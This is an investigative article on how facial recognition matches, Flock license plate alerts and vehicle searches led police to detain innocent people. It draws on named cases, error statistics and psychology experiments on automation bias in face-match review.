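Two armed men robbed a Sunglass Hut store in Houston in January 2022. Two years later, Harvey Murphy sued the store's owner, EssilorLuxottica, and the department store chain Macy's. He alleges that their security staff used facial recognition on the store's video and told police they had identified him as one of the robbers. His lawyers say the companies told police that officers could stop looking.

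A store employee then picked Murphy out of a photo lineup. Murphy's lawyers allege that the company's security staff had met with the employee beforehand. If so, this lineup was even weaker evidence than the ones police in other cities built around a face match, because the witness may have known whom the employer expected them to pick. The detectives had seen neither the search nor the meeting, so they would have had trouble noticing this problem.

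Murphy was in Sacramento, California, at the time of the robbery. Police arrested him in October 2023, after he had moved back to Texas and gone to renew his driver's license. He alleges that three men sexually assaulted him in jail shortly before his release, after his lawyer and the prosecutors had established his whereabouts during the robbery. Like Killinger, he sued the companies behind the match, but his case was much more serious. Police also had far more time, 21 months between the robbery and the arrest, and checking where he had been living would have taken a small part of it.

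### Rite Aid's watchlist

In December 2023, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, took action against Rite Aid, a drugstore chain whose staff had searched an 11-year-old girl after a false match. The case offers the best evidence of how a private watchlist goes wrong because the FTC could demand the company's records.

According to the FTC, Rite Aid and its contractors collected pictures of tens of thousands of people they suspected of crimes or other misconduct. Many of the pictures were blurry frames from store cameras or photographs employees took with their phones. The company did not test the system's accuracy before using it. Staff who received an alert followed customers, told them to leave and sometimes called the police.

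One entry on the list produced more than 900 alerts in five days, at more than 130 stores in cities as far apart as New York and Los Angeles. One person could not have visited that many stores in that time, so anyone looking at the alerts from all the stores together would have seen that the system was matching the picture to strangers. A clerk in Philadelphia saw only that the system had identified a suspect, and an officer called by the clerk would have known even less.

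Rite Aid said it fundamentally disagreed with the allegations. It said they concerned a pilot program in a limited number of stores, which it had ended before the investigation began. The FTC's order banned the company from using facial recognition in its stores for five years and required it to delete the images and any algorithms built from them, but placed no duty on police who respond to calls from its stores.

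### Live alerts in New Orleans

Project NOLA, a private nonprofit founded by a former police officer, runs a network of cameras on homes, bars and shops in New Orleans. About 200 of them could recognize faces. The software compared passersby with a watchlist of wanted people and sent matches directly to officers' phones through an app, showing who had been seen and where.

The Washington Post reported in May 2025 that alerts from Project NOLA had played a part in at least 34 arrests. A 2022 city ordinance allowed police to use facial recognition only to look for particular suspects in violent crimes. They had to send the picture to a state center, where at least two trained examiners had to agree on a match before the center returned a name. These rules were unusually careful, but officers did not apply them to Project NOLA's alerts, which did not go through the examiners. The Post also found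 that the police had left the arrests out of the reports they owed the city council.

The police superintendent, Anne Kirkpatrick, suspended the automatic alerts in April 2025 until she could be sure that they complied with the law. Project NOLA's cameras kept running. In May, after ten men broke out of the city's jail, the cameras detected two of them in the French Quarter, and officers caught one.

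Live alerts are most useful in a case like that, where the danger was immediate and police knew exactly whom they wanted. Officers who stopped the wrong man could also have found out quickly, because the jail had every escapee's fingerprints. The Peppermill had only a photograph of M.E. and a copy of his license, though the license should have been enough to show that Killinger was someone else.

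## License plate alerts and vehicle searches: the right car, the wrong car and the wrong person

At the Peppermill casino, Officer Jager had two driver's licenses to compare and as much time as he wanted, but an officer who gets a plate reader alert may have only a minute or two to decide what to do, based on a screen and a view of the car as it pulls away.

For a license plate alert to be right, someone has to put the correct plate on the hot list and delete it once police no longer want the car, and the camera has to read the passing plate correctly. When police are looking for a person, they also have to work out who was in the car and what the car had to do with the crime. An alert can look like much firmer evidence than a resemblance between two faces, because a plate belongs to one vehicle, but officers have held innocent people at gunpoint or in jail after each of these steps went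 wrong. In most of the cases below, the camera recorded the passing car correctly, although headlines tend to blame the camera.

### When the camera misreads a character

On February 11, 2026, Officer Seth Kinkade of Sherwood, Arkansas, stopped an SUV near two Flock cameras and ordered the driver out at gunpoint. A second officer drew his gun and brought out the driver's partner. They handcuffed both adults while the couple's six-week-old baby sat in the back, according to the Institute for Justice's *Dozens of Innocent Motorists Have Been Pulled Over* (2026). The institute is a nonprofit law firm that represents residents suing San Jose and Norfolk over plate readers.

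Only then did a dispatcher report that the national crime database had no record of the plate. According to Carscoops, Kinkade then told the driver that the SUV's plate was APX 55X and the stolen one was APX 55Y. The officers let the family go. Kinkade could have read the plate's last letter from behind the SUV, and the dispatcher could have checked the plate before anyone drew a gun.

In April 2024, police in Toledo, Ohio, stopped Brandon Upchurch in his own red Dodge Ram because a Flock camera had misread the 7 on his plate as a 2, and the resulting number matched a stolen vehicle's. Officers ordered him out at gunpoint and set a dog on him as he was getting to the ground, because they thought he was about to run. He went to the hospital and then spent several hours in a cell before police realized he had been telling the truth. Jalopnik's *Flock Cameras Are Going To Get Drivers Killed*,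 which draws on a Business Insider report, describes the aftermath. Upchurch could no longer lift heavy objects or operate a forklift, so he lost his livelihood. He sold the truck to pay his rent, lost his home anyway and moved in with his mother.

An officer in Gunnison, Colorado, did check with dispatch first. Shortly after midnight on September 27, 2026, Kimberly Yadon was driving her daughter and another 15-year-old home from a homecoming bonfire when Officer Chester Morris received a Flock alert for a stolen vehicle on his phone. One character in the alert did not match Yadon's plate. Morris reported that the picture was dark and blurry and that he read its third character as a K, which matched the car he saw. He asked dispatch to run the plate, and they found no record of a stolen car. He asked again with the letter O in place of a zero, and they still found none.

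Morris followed the car anyway and stopped it at gunpoint, according to Focal News' *Gunnison police stop mother and teens at gunpoint* (2026). He lowered the gun when he recognized Yadon's daughter from his work at her school. "This will probably be the wrong vehicle. I know these kids," he told the deputies beside him. After Yadon drove off, dispatch told Morris that the stolen plate belonged to a trailer. The department apologized and stopped responding to Flock alerts.

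A plate reader can also get every character right and still match the wrong vehicle. In August 2020, police in Aurora, Colorado, held a woman and four children at gunpoint after an alert on their blue SUV. According to the Denver television station 9NEWS, the SUV had the same plate number as a stolen motorcycle from Montana, though the Institute for Justice lists the case as a misread plate. The readers did not recognize states. "It just reads the numbers," said the police chief, Vanessa Wilson, who added that her officers should have confirmed that the car was stolen. Comparing the alert with the SUV would have shown them that the stolen vehicle was a motorcycle.

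Misreads are the easiest plate reader errors to catch, because an officer can read the plate on the car, check the state and ask dispatch what kind of vehicle it belongs to. These checks usually reveal the mistake within minutes, but by then the officers may have drawn their guns.

### When the hot list is wrong

Rereading the plate does not help if the hot list is wrong, because the plate on the car matches the entry. Guessing Headlights' *Colorado Grandma Keeps Getting Pulled Over* describes a 76-year-old Colorado woman whom police have stopped repeatedly. Somebody had confused a zero with the letter O when entering a suspect's plate, and the mistaken version was her plate, so the system flagged her car as having stolen plates. The article's text explains that the camera read her plate correctly and matched it to the bad entry, although its headline blames cameras that cannot tell a zero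 from an O.

Kyle Dausman, who drives a truck in the same state, had the same problem. Police in Cherry Hills Village, near Denver, stopped him over a warrant for another man, who had missed a court date in Gilpin County. When they stopped him a second time, the officer recognized him and quickly let him go. The police chief, Jason Lyons, told 9NEWS that the cameras had worked as designed and that the other man's plate was in the database in two versions, one with a zero and one with an O, Jalopnik reports.

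The Colorado State Patrol said Dausman's plate got on the list because a court clerk had submitted the wrong plate number. But Lyons said the double entry "wasn't a mistake", and the Institute for Justice reports that officers elsewhere enter several variations of a plate, partly to allow for cameras that misread characters. If that happened here, the false alerts resulted from a precaution against misreading.

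Entering both the O and the zero version of a wanted car's plate makes cameras less likely to miss the car. But if the state has issued the other version to someone else, every correct reading of that person's plate sets off an alert, rather than only an occasional misreading. If that driver passes five cameras a day, that makes about 150 alerts a month, and a stop becomes likely whenever an officer is nearby.

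Colorado's plate design made the confusion easier. Since 2018 the state has issued plates with four letters and two numbers, all on the same side. The motor vehicle division told Carscoops that in 2024 it stopped putting the letter O in the fourth position to keep police, particularly in other states, from misreading it. Plates already issued with an O there presumably stayed in use.

Dausman could not get the entry corrected. Cherry Hills Village suppressed the alert in its own system but had no authority over the statewide list, so other departments still received it. The Gilpin County sheriff's office said the warrant belonged to the State Patrol, and the State Patrol said only Gilpin County could fix it. According to Guessing Headlights' *Colorado Man Keeps Getting Pulled Over by Police Thanks to a Typo*, officials also told Dausman he would need the suspect's name, which they would not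 give him because the investigation was still open. The Institute for Justice lists three Colorado drivers whom police stopped repeatedly over a mistaken hot list entry between August 2025 and April 2026. One is from Cherry Hills, and the 76-year-old woman may be one of the other two.

Unlike the officers in Dausman's case, who each saw only a fresh alert, police in Plymouth, Minnesota, had days to check theirs. In June 2026 they were looking for a Range Rover that Joel Feder, an editor at the car website The Drive, had on loan for a review. Feder recalls in *How Flock Cameras Wrongly Tracked Me for Days Over Stolen Plates* that officers said they had followed him around town through Flock cameras but kept losing the trail because he parked the car in his garage. They eventually surrounded him and his wife outside a Kohl's store. The stop involved four police cars and took about an hour to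 sort out, according to Tom's Hardware's *Flock cameras mistakenly track car reviewer over 'stolen' tags*.

The Los Angeles County Sheriff's Office had entered a missing plate incorrectly and marked it as stolen, though its owner had reported it lost, Jalopnik reports. The officers in Minnesota did not compare the full plate on the Range Rover with the one on their list. The car's identification number came back clean, but they still thought the plates were stolen. A call to Los Angeles might have cleared it up.

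A plate can be on the wrong car even when the alert-list entry and the camera's reading are both accurate. In March 2026, police in Hayward, California, ordered 65-year-old Ann Nomura out of her car with her hands up after a Flock reader picked up a plate tied to a serious crime. Thieves had swapped her plates for stolen ones, according to SFist's *Police Pull Oakland Woman Over* (2026). An officer could notice such a swap by looking up the plate's make and model, unless the thieves had chosen a car of the same kind. Police probably had good reason to stop Nomura in some way, but they still needed to find out whether she had anything to do with the crime.

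### When nobody deletes the entry

Amber Newell's car was on a hot list in connection with a homicide in Milwaukee, Wisconsin. By her account, Milwaukee police pulled her over with guns drawn on Monday, August 3, 2026, towed the car and let her go without saying why. That Thursday afternoon, a Flock camera on Interstate 94 flagged the car again, and police in the suburb of Brookfield surrounded it. "Every time I close my eyes, all I can see is guns," Newell said in FOX6 News' *Flock system mix-up, Brookfield traffic stop of wrong person*.

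Brookfield officers called Milwaukee and learned that police there no longer needed the car or the people in it. Milwaukee police said the fault was not Flock's. Their staff should have deleted the alert days earlier, according to Fstoppers' *A Flock Camera Flagged Her Car in a Homicide by Mistake*. Brookfield's chief, Christopher Garcia, said his officers had acted consistently with the information they had.

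Garcia's defense is reasonable but incomplete. The camera had read the plate correctly, the entry listed that car, and a homicide is a good reason for caution. Sherwood's officers could have found their mistake by reading the plate, but nothing about Newell's car would have shown that the alert was out of date. Only Milwaukee knew that, and Brookfield found out with one phone call, made after the stop. An officer may not want to wait for an answer when a moving car may hold a killer, so the department that creates an alert has a heavy responsibility to cancel it.

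It is harder to tell what went wrong on the Monday. If Milwaukee police still wanted the car that day, their officers acted on a current alert, and the stop may have ended their interest in the car. If the alert was already out of date, the department's own officers were the first it misled. Milwaukee police declined an interview. Newell lost two jobs because of the stop and has hired a lawyer, according to FOX 13 News Utah's *Woman hires attorney after Flock camera database error leads to gunpoint stop* (2026).

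Stale stolen-car entries are a particular danger to people whose cars really were stolen. After police return a recovered car, the next person to drive it past a camera is most likely the owner or, if it is a rental, a customer who has never heard of the theft. The Institute for Justice describes two such stops of recovered rental cars, in Hercules, California, in 2018 and in Greenville, South Carolina, in 2022. In Hercules, officers held the driver and his brother at gunpoint.

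The best count of these errors comes from the inspector general of the Los Angeles Police Department (LAPD), who reviewed its plate readers for August and September 2025. Officers accepted 161 alerts as accurate plate matches, but investigation showed that the vehicles were not stolen. In many cases, the plate had stayed on the list after police recovered the car. The department said such errors generally happen because another police force or an owner is slow to clear a plate, which is outside its control.

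404 Media's *LAPD Regularly Pulled Over Innocent People* describes this as 161 innocent people pulled over in two months. The inspector general counted alerts, which may not equal the number of people stopped, because an officer can confirm a match without making a stop and one car can set off several alerts. The 161 excludes misread plates, since the plate matched in every case. Not all the alerts came from Flock cameras, because the department also used Motorola and Axon cameras.

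A mistaken license plate alert can be dangerous. The inspector general found that Los Angeles officers often treat an alert as grounds for a "high-risk" stop, in which they call for backup, air support and a supervisor and order the driver out of the car. Department policy requires officers to try to verify an alert before a stop, but 404 Media reports that they often don't.

### When the sighting is true but the conclusion is false

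A vehicle search starts with a crime and looks for cars that were nearby. Boulder County District Court's *Order Denying Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2026), issued in November in a lawsuit over Boulder's cameras, describes the tools Flock gives police. The judge took the plaintiffs' account as true for that ruling, so the details are still allegations. Flock's software records make, model and color, as well as features such as bumper stickers, roof racks and body damage. Officers can search by typing a description in ordinary language, or map everywhere a particular car has passed a camera.

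The number of innocent cars that fit a description is roughly the number of cars recorded multiplied by the share that fit. If one car in 2,000 is a black SUV of a certain model and the cameras recorded 50,000 cars in the relevant hours, a search would return about 25 of them. Each of those is only a lead without a partial plate, which can cut the list to one or two.

Chrisanna Elser, a financial advisor in Denver, received a criminal summons because her truck was near a theft. On September 22, 2025, somebody took a package worth $25 or less from a doorstep in Bow Mar, a small town that begins about 50 feet from Elser's home. Five days later Sergeant Jamie Milliman of the Columbine Valley police, who also cover Bow Mar, came to her door. According to Flock's cameras, her green Rivian truck had spent 17 minutes in Bow Mar around noon on September 22, arriving at 11:52 a.m. Milliman also had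 a doorbell video of the thief, whom he took to be Elser. "One hundred percent. No doubt," he told her, The Colorado Sun (2025) reported.

Elser had been in Bow Mar for a noon appointment with her tailor. The shop is more than a quarter of a mile from the doorstep, about a minute by car, so the times and distances could not clear her, but they were also very weak evidence against her. Apparently to show how much the cameras recorded, Milliman mentioned that she had driven through the town about 20 times in the past month. Such frequent trips made her presence on the day of the theft less incriminating.

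Milliman refused to show her the doorbell video and turned down the recordings from her truck, saying she could bring them to court. Body camera footage shows that an officer also yelled at her on the phone when she said she had evidence that would clear her, according to 404 Media's *Cop Used Flock to Wrongfully Accuse a Woman*. She collected the evidence herself, including truck camera recordings of two trips through Bow Mar without a stop and the tailor's pictures of her entering and leaving. She also found the doorbell video on a neighborhood website, and it showed a thief running away without getting into a truck. On October 15 the police chief, Bret Cottrell, voided the summons and complimented her on her evidence ("nicely done btw").

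Cottrell told The Colorado Sun that his officers cannot see people inside a car. After a crime, he said, they check the cameras to "see who was in the town" at the time. This is a sensible first step because it might turn up a witness or a car that someone else saw at the house. But it cannot show which of those people was the thief, or whether the thief came by car.

Elser filed a proposed class action in federal court on October 5, 2026, against Flock, both towns, Milliman and Cottrell (Luckey, 2026, *Flock Safety Sued After Police Track Colorado Woman and Wrongly Accuse Her*). Slashdot's *Another Woman Sues Flock For Mistaken Crime Accusation By Police* (2026) reports that about a week earlier a Florida woman had also sued Flock over a mistaken accusation. Cottrell declined to comment on the Elser case in 2025, citing the open theft investigation, and Milliman did not answer The Colorado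 Sun's email. No ruling in Elser's suit was known as of early December 2026.

Time and distance should have ruled out Hugo Parra. In November 2025, San Diego police were looking for a red Alfa Romeo with tinted windows and a man in a gray hoodie after someone tried to steal a car at gunpoint. They didn't have even a partial plate number. A Flock search returned a red Alfa Romeo that belonged to a friend of Parra's. Parra was riding in it, wearing a white hoodie. Officers arrested all three people in the car based on the Flock data and a witness statement, and Parra spent nearly a month in jail over the holidays.

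Parra's lawyer, Alex Coolman, says the camera's own timestamp put the car five miles from the crime when it happened, according to Ars Technica's *Man jailed for a month* (2026). A detective can test any sighting like this with one division, taking the distance between the camera and the crime and dividing it by the time between them:

required speed = distance / time between the sighting and the crime

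A car can easily cover five miles of a city in ten minutes, at an average of 30 miles an hour. To do it in two minutes, it would have to average 150, and it could not be in both places at the same time. If Coolman is right about the timestamp, the record that police used to arrest Parra was nearly an alibi for the car. That alibi would fail only if the camera's clock was wrong or the victim was mistaken about when the crime happened, and police could have checked both. Coolman adds that they could have looked at the location data from Parra's phone. Parra is suing over his arrest, and no outcome was known as of early December 2026.

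The witness statement also deserves some caution. A witness who has described a red Alfa Romeo and then sees one may well connect the man in it with the crime, just as a witness shown a lookalike's photograph may pick the lookalike from a lineup.

In April 2026, investigators in Volusia County, Florida, searched the Flock system for a black Dodge Durango involved in a fatal hit-and-run. They mistook Lindsey Isaacs's black Durango for the one at the scene, and she spent 13 days in jail before her lawyer could prove her innocence. The search correctly returned a black Durango, although the headline of KBPI's *Flock Camera Error Led To Innocent Florida Woman’s 13 Days In Jail* (2026) calls this a camera error.

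Investigators looking for a Durango still have to distinguish the one in the crash from others. After a fatal collision, fresh damage is the obvious sign, but a partial plate or a missing piece of trim could help too. They also need to place the car at the scene when the crash happened. A sighting several miles away, an hour earlier or later, is consistent with involvement but would fit many uninvolved drivers as well.

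The four longest detentions in the Institute for Justice's list all began with a link between a car and an earlier crime.

| Person | Place and date | Crime | Time in jail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ladavius McNair | Atlanta, October 2024 | Road rage shooting | 30 days |
| Hugo Parra | San Diego, November 2025 | Attempted carjacking | Nearly a month |
| Lindsey Isaacs | Volusia County, Florida, April 2026 | Fatal hit-and-run | 13 days |
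| Maurice Walters | Port Canaveral, Florida, April 2024 | Police chase | 12 days |

Drivers whose plates a camera misread were often in more immediate danger, but the longest jail stay listed for any of them is Upchurch's few hours. The difference makes sense because anybody can check a misread plate by looking at the car, while checking a claim about where the car was last week requires other records. If police don't look for those records, the suspect has to find them from a cell. But when officers citing a Flock picture accused Amadeus Purcell of Reidsville, North Carolina, of reckless driving in August 2026, he had a Wendy's receipt in his car that showed he had been elsewhere.

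Police can also identify the right car but detain the wrong person. In Redmond, Washington, in August 2025, officers detained a suspect's father after data in the Flock system linked him to the suspect's vehicle. Earlier that year, officers in Cumberland, Rhode Island, used a Flock photograph to try to identify the driver of a car they were pursuing. They arrested someone else, who sued. In the summer of 2026, police in Auburn, Washington, arrested a man after using Flock cameras to track a suspect, then released him and arrested another man. A police spokesperson said the released man had "no involvement," according to Kent Reporter's *Auburn Police use of Flock cameras leads to arrest of wrong man*.

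### How often the readers and the lists are wrong

No national database of plate reader errors exists, so the Institute for Justice compiled its own list from news reports and court records. When it published the list in July 2026, it had found at least 27 cases since 2018, most of them since 2023. The list now has 37 entries. It covers only fixed cameras and excludes plate readers on patrol cars, traffic cameras and toll cameras.

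Plate readers caused about a third of the mistakes in the 27 cases. People caused the rest by entering wrong information or misinterpreting what the system showed them. The institute describes both the Aurora stop and the Feder stop as misreads, though the Aurora reader had the number right and a sheriff's office in Los Angeles had entered Feder's plate wrongly. Counting those two as human errors would lower the readers' share. But a reader that cannot tell a Montana plate from a Colorado one has a design flaw, so its maker shares the blame with the officers for what follows.

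In nearly two-thirds of the cases, officers pointed guns at innocent people before realizing their error. A gunpoint stop of a family makes the news and a polite five-minute stop usually doesn't, so the list surely undercounts plate reader mistakes and probably overstates the share that involve drawn guns. By the list's labels, 29 of the 37 entries involve Flock cameras. Flock is the leading supplier, so this is roughly what one would expect even if its cameras were no worse than anyone else's.

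Flock claims that its cameras accurately capture 93 percent of passing plates, according to the institute, and its marketing claims more than 20 billion readings a month. The institute concludes that well over a billion readings a month are inaccurate. Jalopnik found accuracy claims as high as 99 percent, which would still leave 200 million inaccurate readings a month. Most of these errors would not set off an alert, because most wrong readings don't match any wanted plate. The remaining 7 percent may also include plates that the camera could not read at all, and an unread plate cannot set off an alert.

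The share of alerts that are wrong is what matters to a driver, and it can be a very different number. Records from Roseville, California, which the institute dates to January 2023, cover 1,427 Flock alerts over two years for cars that were supposedly stolen or used in a felony. The camera had misread the plate in 71 percent of them, or about 1,010 alerts.

The two figures are compatible because hardly any passing car is wanted. Let r be the share of plates the cameras read correctly, w the share of passing cars that police really want, and q the chance that a wrong reading happens to match a plate on the hot list. Then, roughly:

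share of alerts that are misreads = (1 − r)q / [(1 − r)q + rw]

Suppose, using numbers invented for illustration, that cameras read a million plates, ten of them on wanted cars. At 93 percent accuracy, they catch about nine of the ten and misread 70,000 plates. If one in 3,000 of those misreadings matches an entry on the list, the cameras send about 23 false alerts, and roughly 70 percent of all alerts are false, as in Roseville. At 99 percent accuracy, they would send about ten correct alerts and three false ones. A few points of reading accuracy therefore make a large difference to the officer who receives the alert, and Roseville's figure may not hold for newer cameras.

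The same arithmetic shows how useful a call to dispatch is. Suppose an alert has a 29 percent chance of being correct, as in Roseville, and dispatch fails to find a record for one in 20 stolen cars, perhaps because the report is very recent. If dispatch finds no record, the chance that the car is stolen drops to about 2 percent. Dispatch had told Morris that it found no record before he stopped Yadon's car in Gunnison.

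Oak Park, Illinois, is the only place the institute found that regularly publishes such errors. In a typical reporting period, officers released the driver because of a problem with the data in at least a third of the traffic stops that followed a Flock alert. The figure excludes alerts that officers dismissed before making a stop, and it includes bad entries as well as misreads. It can't be averaged with Roseville's figure or ranked against it, but neither supports the idea that an alert is nearly always right. In 2025, the oversight board that publishes the reports found "no evidence whatsoever" that the readers had played a meaningful role in solving any crime in Oak Park. The village ended its contract that August.

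### Flock's reply

*Flock Camera Alerts Lead to Armed Stops of Innocent Drivers, Records Show* (Focal News, 2026) reports that Flock describes its alerts as only investigative leads, and cites body camera footage of officers treating them as probable cause. Flock told FOX6 News that its readers "capture objective, point-in-time images" of vehicles in public and do not identify individuals. It also said that more than 40 courts had upheld responsibly deployed plate readers, though whether a city may run the cameras is a different question from whether an officer had grounds for a particular stop.

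"Lead" is an accurate term for the result of a vehicle search, and police in San Diego and Bow Mar should have treated theirs as one. The software did not require Milliman to write a summons before looking at Elser's evidence. The company can also fairly point out that it does not decide which plates go on a police hot list or when they come off. Milwaukee police blamed their own staff for Newell's stop.

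The reply that results are only leads is weaker for hot list alerts. A detective can spend a week checking a name from a face search, but a patrol officer gets an alert in real time, about a car that may be gone in a minute. Alerts are meant to get police to the car quickly, and their designers know that many officers will respond by making a stop. A high share of misreads is therefore a fault in the product, even if every customer has agreed to treat alerts as leads. Officers can still make the two quickest checks, reading the plate and calling dispatch, while they follow the car.

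Flock also told FOX6 News that agencies across the country had solved "countless serious crimes" with its technology and that removing it would leave victims waiting longer for justice, but it gave no number in that statement. The Los Angeles inspector general reported that in the same two months as the 161 mistaken alerts, the department recovered 337 stolen cars, and plate reader data led to 74 arrests. The cameras made more than 210.5 million readings in that time, about 625,000 for each recovered car. Officers took no action on 4,575 of the 5,911 different plates the system tracked. They confirmed about one alert that turned out to be wrong for every two cars the department recovered. Some of those cars might have turned up without a camera, but a stolen car is a serious loss to someone who needs it to get to work.

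## Why people defer to the software

In two cases, officers already had information that should have stopped them. Dispatchers twice told Officer Chester Morris that they had no record of a stolen vehicle before he stopped Kimberly Yadon's car at gunpoint in Gunnison, Colorado. In Reno, Officer Richard Jager had seen a valid driver's license in Jason Killinger's name when he decided to arrest Killinger as somebody else.

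Overreliance, which psychologists call automation bias, means giving a software result more weight than it deserves, at the expense of other evidence. But deferring to software is often sensible. Modern face recognition is often much better than the average person at comparing faces, according to *Automated face recognition assists with low-prevalence face identity mismatches*, so a passport clerk who trusts its result over a vague impression will usually be right. A person and a program could do better together than either alone if the person corrected the program's mistakes and accepted its result when they were mistaken. In the few experiments on such teams, people have fallen well short of that.

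Deference becomes overreliance when the result is weaker than the person assumes, or when the person discounts better evidence that points the other way.

### Three things that resemble it

A software error is a wrong output, such as a misread plate or the wrong person at the top of a candidate list, and people can catch it before it does harm. The first guard who approached Killinger at the casino looked at his license, apologized and backed off. People can also rely too much on a correct output. Flock's cameras accurately recorded Chrisanna Elser's truck in a small town, and a sergeant took that as proof that she had stolen a package there.

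Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for support for a suspicion one already holds, whatever its source. Jager seems to have both deferred to the software and shown confirmation bias in one night. His suspicion came from the casino's software, and he then explained away the license with a theory about a contact at the motor vehicle department. An officer with a firm suspicion from any other source might have come up with the same theory.

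An officer can conceal weak evidence without trusting the software. The detective who sought Randal Reid's arrest did not tell the judge that the name came from a Clearview search. If he had thought the match was powerful evidence, he would have had a good reason to mention it. He may have doubted that it would persuade the judge, or his office may have routinely left its tools out of warrant applications. The investigator in Robert Dillon's case cited facial recognition but allegedly left out that Dillon lived in Fort Myers. He may have trusted the match and still hidden facts that counted against it.

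### How well people check a match unaided

Police rules usually require a person to review the search results before an arrest. *Peepers & Pixels* (2025), a study of how well people recognize low-resolution faces, quotes guidelines that call this review "arguably the most important" step.

*Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (White, Dunn and colleagues, 2015) measured how well people check the matches that the software suggests. The study used Australian passport photographs and the software that the country's passport staff used to look for fraud. Each participant saw an applicant's photograph above eight others, most or all of them lookalikes that the software had found in a database of more than a million. Participants had 18 seconds per list to pick out an older photograph of the applicant or answer that there was none. Half of the lists contained one.

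The 48 untrained participants gave the right answer 47.6 percent of the time, and the 24 passport officers, who checked such lists in their daily work, were right 48.1 percent of the time. Answering "not there" every time would have scored 50 percent. Seven specialist examiners, whose job was to compare faces in suspected fraud cases, were right 69.1 percent of the time. They did better because they picked the wrong face less often, an error that can put an innocent person in jail. They missed the right face about as often as the other groups.

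Years on the job made no difference to accuracy, although individual scores ranged from 20 to 85 percent. A detective who has reviewed thousands of searches may therefore be no more accurate than a new recruit, particularly if nobody tells the detective which matches were wrong.

Some features of the test made it harder than a police search. A third of the applicants were children, whose faces change quickly, and the adults' older photographs had been taken almost ten years earlier on average. But passport photographs are far clearer than most surveillance stills. White and colleagues found that people did badly even when the applicant was not in the list, so aging cannot explain all the errors. They blame the software's ability to find close lookalikes in a huge database.

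The researchers in this experiment shuffled the eight photographs and showed no scores, so participants had no ranking or score to defer to. Their errors therefore reflect how hard it is to compare strangers' faces.

*Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (Edakoth, Howard and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test with current software. The researchers ran photographs of about 2,100 people through four commercial programs, which made nearly nine million comparisons, and selected pairs of strangers with high similarity scores. Each of 801 untrained volunteers then judged twelve pairs, nine of strangers and three of the same person, without seeing any verdict from the software.

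The volunteers did worse on the pairs that the software scored as most alike. They wrongly accepted 8.5 percent of pairs as the same person when the similarity score was one that only 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 pairs of strangers reach, and 21 percent when the score was a hundred times rarer. This error rate also varied nearly twofold between programs that were about equally accurate, so one department's reviewers may face harder lookalikes than another's.

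A strict threshold still protects innocent people overall because so few strangers pass it. In ten million comparisons of strangers, about 9,000 would score in the looser band and about 90 in the stricter one. At the rates in the experiment, reviewers would wrongly accept about 765 of the 9,000 and 19 of the 90.

Police usually search galleries of millions of photos without a threshold, so they lack this protection. Their reviewers can face closer lookalikes than any in the experiment, and Edakoth and colleagues expect reviewers to do even worse at telling them apart.

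Still, untrained people caught about four in five of the hardest false matches, so human review does filter out errors. But the photographs were clear and front-facing, and the volunteers may have grown used to answering "different", since three quarters of the pairs showed two different people.

### What a verdict changes

Police reviewers usually know what the software returned. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, tested the effect of that knowledge. They recruited 376 volunteers in Maryland and analyzed the answers of 343, excluding those who failed a check with celebrity faces. Each volunteer rated twelve difficult pairs of faces on a seven-point scale, from absolutely certain they were different people to absolutely certain they were the same person.

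One group of 120 saw only the faces. Another 120 also saw a label on each pair, "same person" or "different people", and believed a human had made the decision. The remaining 103 saw the same labels but believed a computer had made it. The labels carried no information, because the researchers labeled each pair "same" for half of the volunteers and "different" for the other half.

| Label on the pair | Strangers judged to be the same person | Same-person pairs judged correctly |
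|---|---|---|
| "Same person" | 25% | 72% |
| None | 19% | 70% |
| "Different people" | 17% | 66% |

The labels changed people's answers without making them any worse at seeing differences. Howard and colleagues separated the two effects with signal detection theory, a standard method for studying judgments under uncertainty. Let H be the share of same-person pairs that people call the same, and F the share of stranger pairs that they call the same. The function z converts a share into a position on a bell curve. Then:

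d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

d′ measures how well people tell matching pairs of faces from non-matching ones, and c measures how much likeness they require before answering "same". With the "same" label, d′ was 1.24 and c was 0.05. With the "different" label, d′ was 1.38 and c was 0.27. Only the difference in c exceeded the margin of error. People who saw the "same" label distinguished the pairs about as well as the others did, but they accepted a weaker resemblance as a match. In the middle of the scale, the shift was a full step, for example from "not sure" to "somewhat certain" that the faces matched.

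A shift of this size makes a reviewer's agreement weaker evidence. Suppose again that a match from a poor still has a 44 percent chance of being right. At the experiment's rates, agreement from a reviewer who has seen no verdict raises that chance to about 74 percent, while agreement from one who has already seen "same person" raises it to about 69 percent. A department could therefore get somewhat better evidence from the same reviewer by withholding the verdict until the reviewer has decided.

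People who saw no label still mistook strangers for the same person 19 percent of the time, so most of the mistakes would have happened without one. People disagreed with three quarters of the false "same" labels. If they had trusted the computer blindly, the effect would have been much larger.

Fysh and Bindemann (2018), in *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching*, showed people the verdicts of a made-up algorithm that was right on 60 percent of trials, wrong on 20 percent and undecided on the rest. When the algorithm was undecided, participants correctly identified between 40 and 69 percent of the pairs that showed two different people, depending on the experiment. They generally did worse when it gave a wrong answer than when it gave none. Participants followed the verdicts even when told to ignore them, according to *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching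 Task*, so a printed warning that a match is only a lead may do little to stop police from relying on it.

Time pressure makes people rely more on the algorithm, according to that study's title. *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions* (Barragan, Howard and colleagues, 2022) found that face masks do too. The attacker in the video that led police to Christopher Gatlin wore a surgical mask and a hood.

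Unlike police officers, these volunteers had nothing at stake. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) collected experiments on how people use AI advice in many kinds of work. Nine found automation bias and four did not. Many of the nine used online workers who earn more by finishing quickly, or tasks the participants knew nothing about. The bias was much weaker, or absent, when experts did a task from their own job.

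The laboratory percentages may not apply directly to detectives. But detectives are experts in investigating, which is a different skill from comparing strangers' faces. Passport officers did no better than students at comparing faces, even though it is part of their job. A detective's expertise should help most with the rest of the file, such as alibis, heights and phone records.

### What police already had

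In the cases below, evidence pointing away from the suspect was available by the time of the arrest or stop, and often well before. The last column describes what happened to that evidence.

| Person | What the software returned | Contrary fact at hand | When somebody checked it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Oliver, Detroit | Face match | Tattoos covering both arms | After the arrest |
| Randal Reid, Louisiana warrant | Face match | A mole that the man in the footage lacked | After his family sent pictures; he spent six days in jail |
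| Porcha Woodruff, Detroit | Match to an old booking photograph | Eight months pregnant | Visible at her door, but police arrested her |
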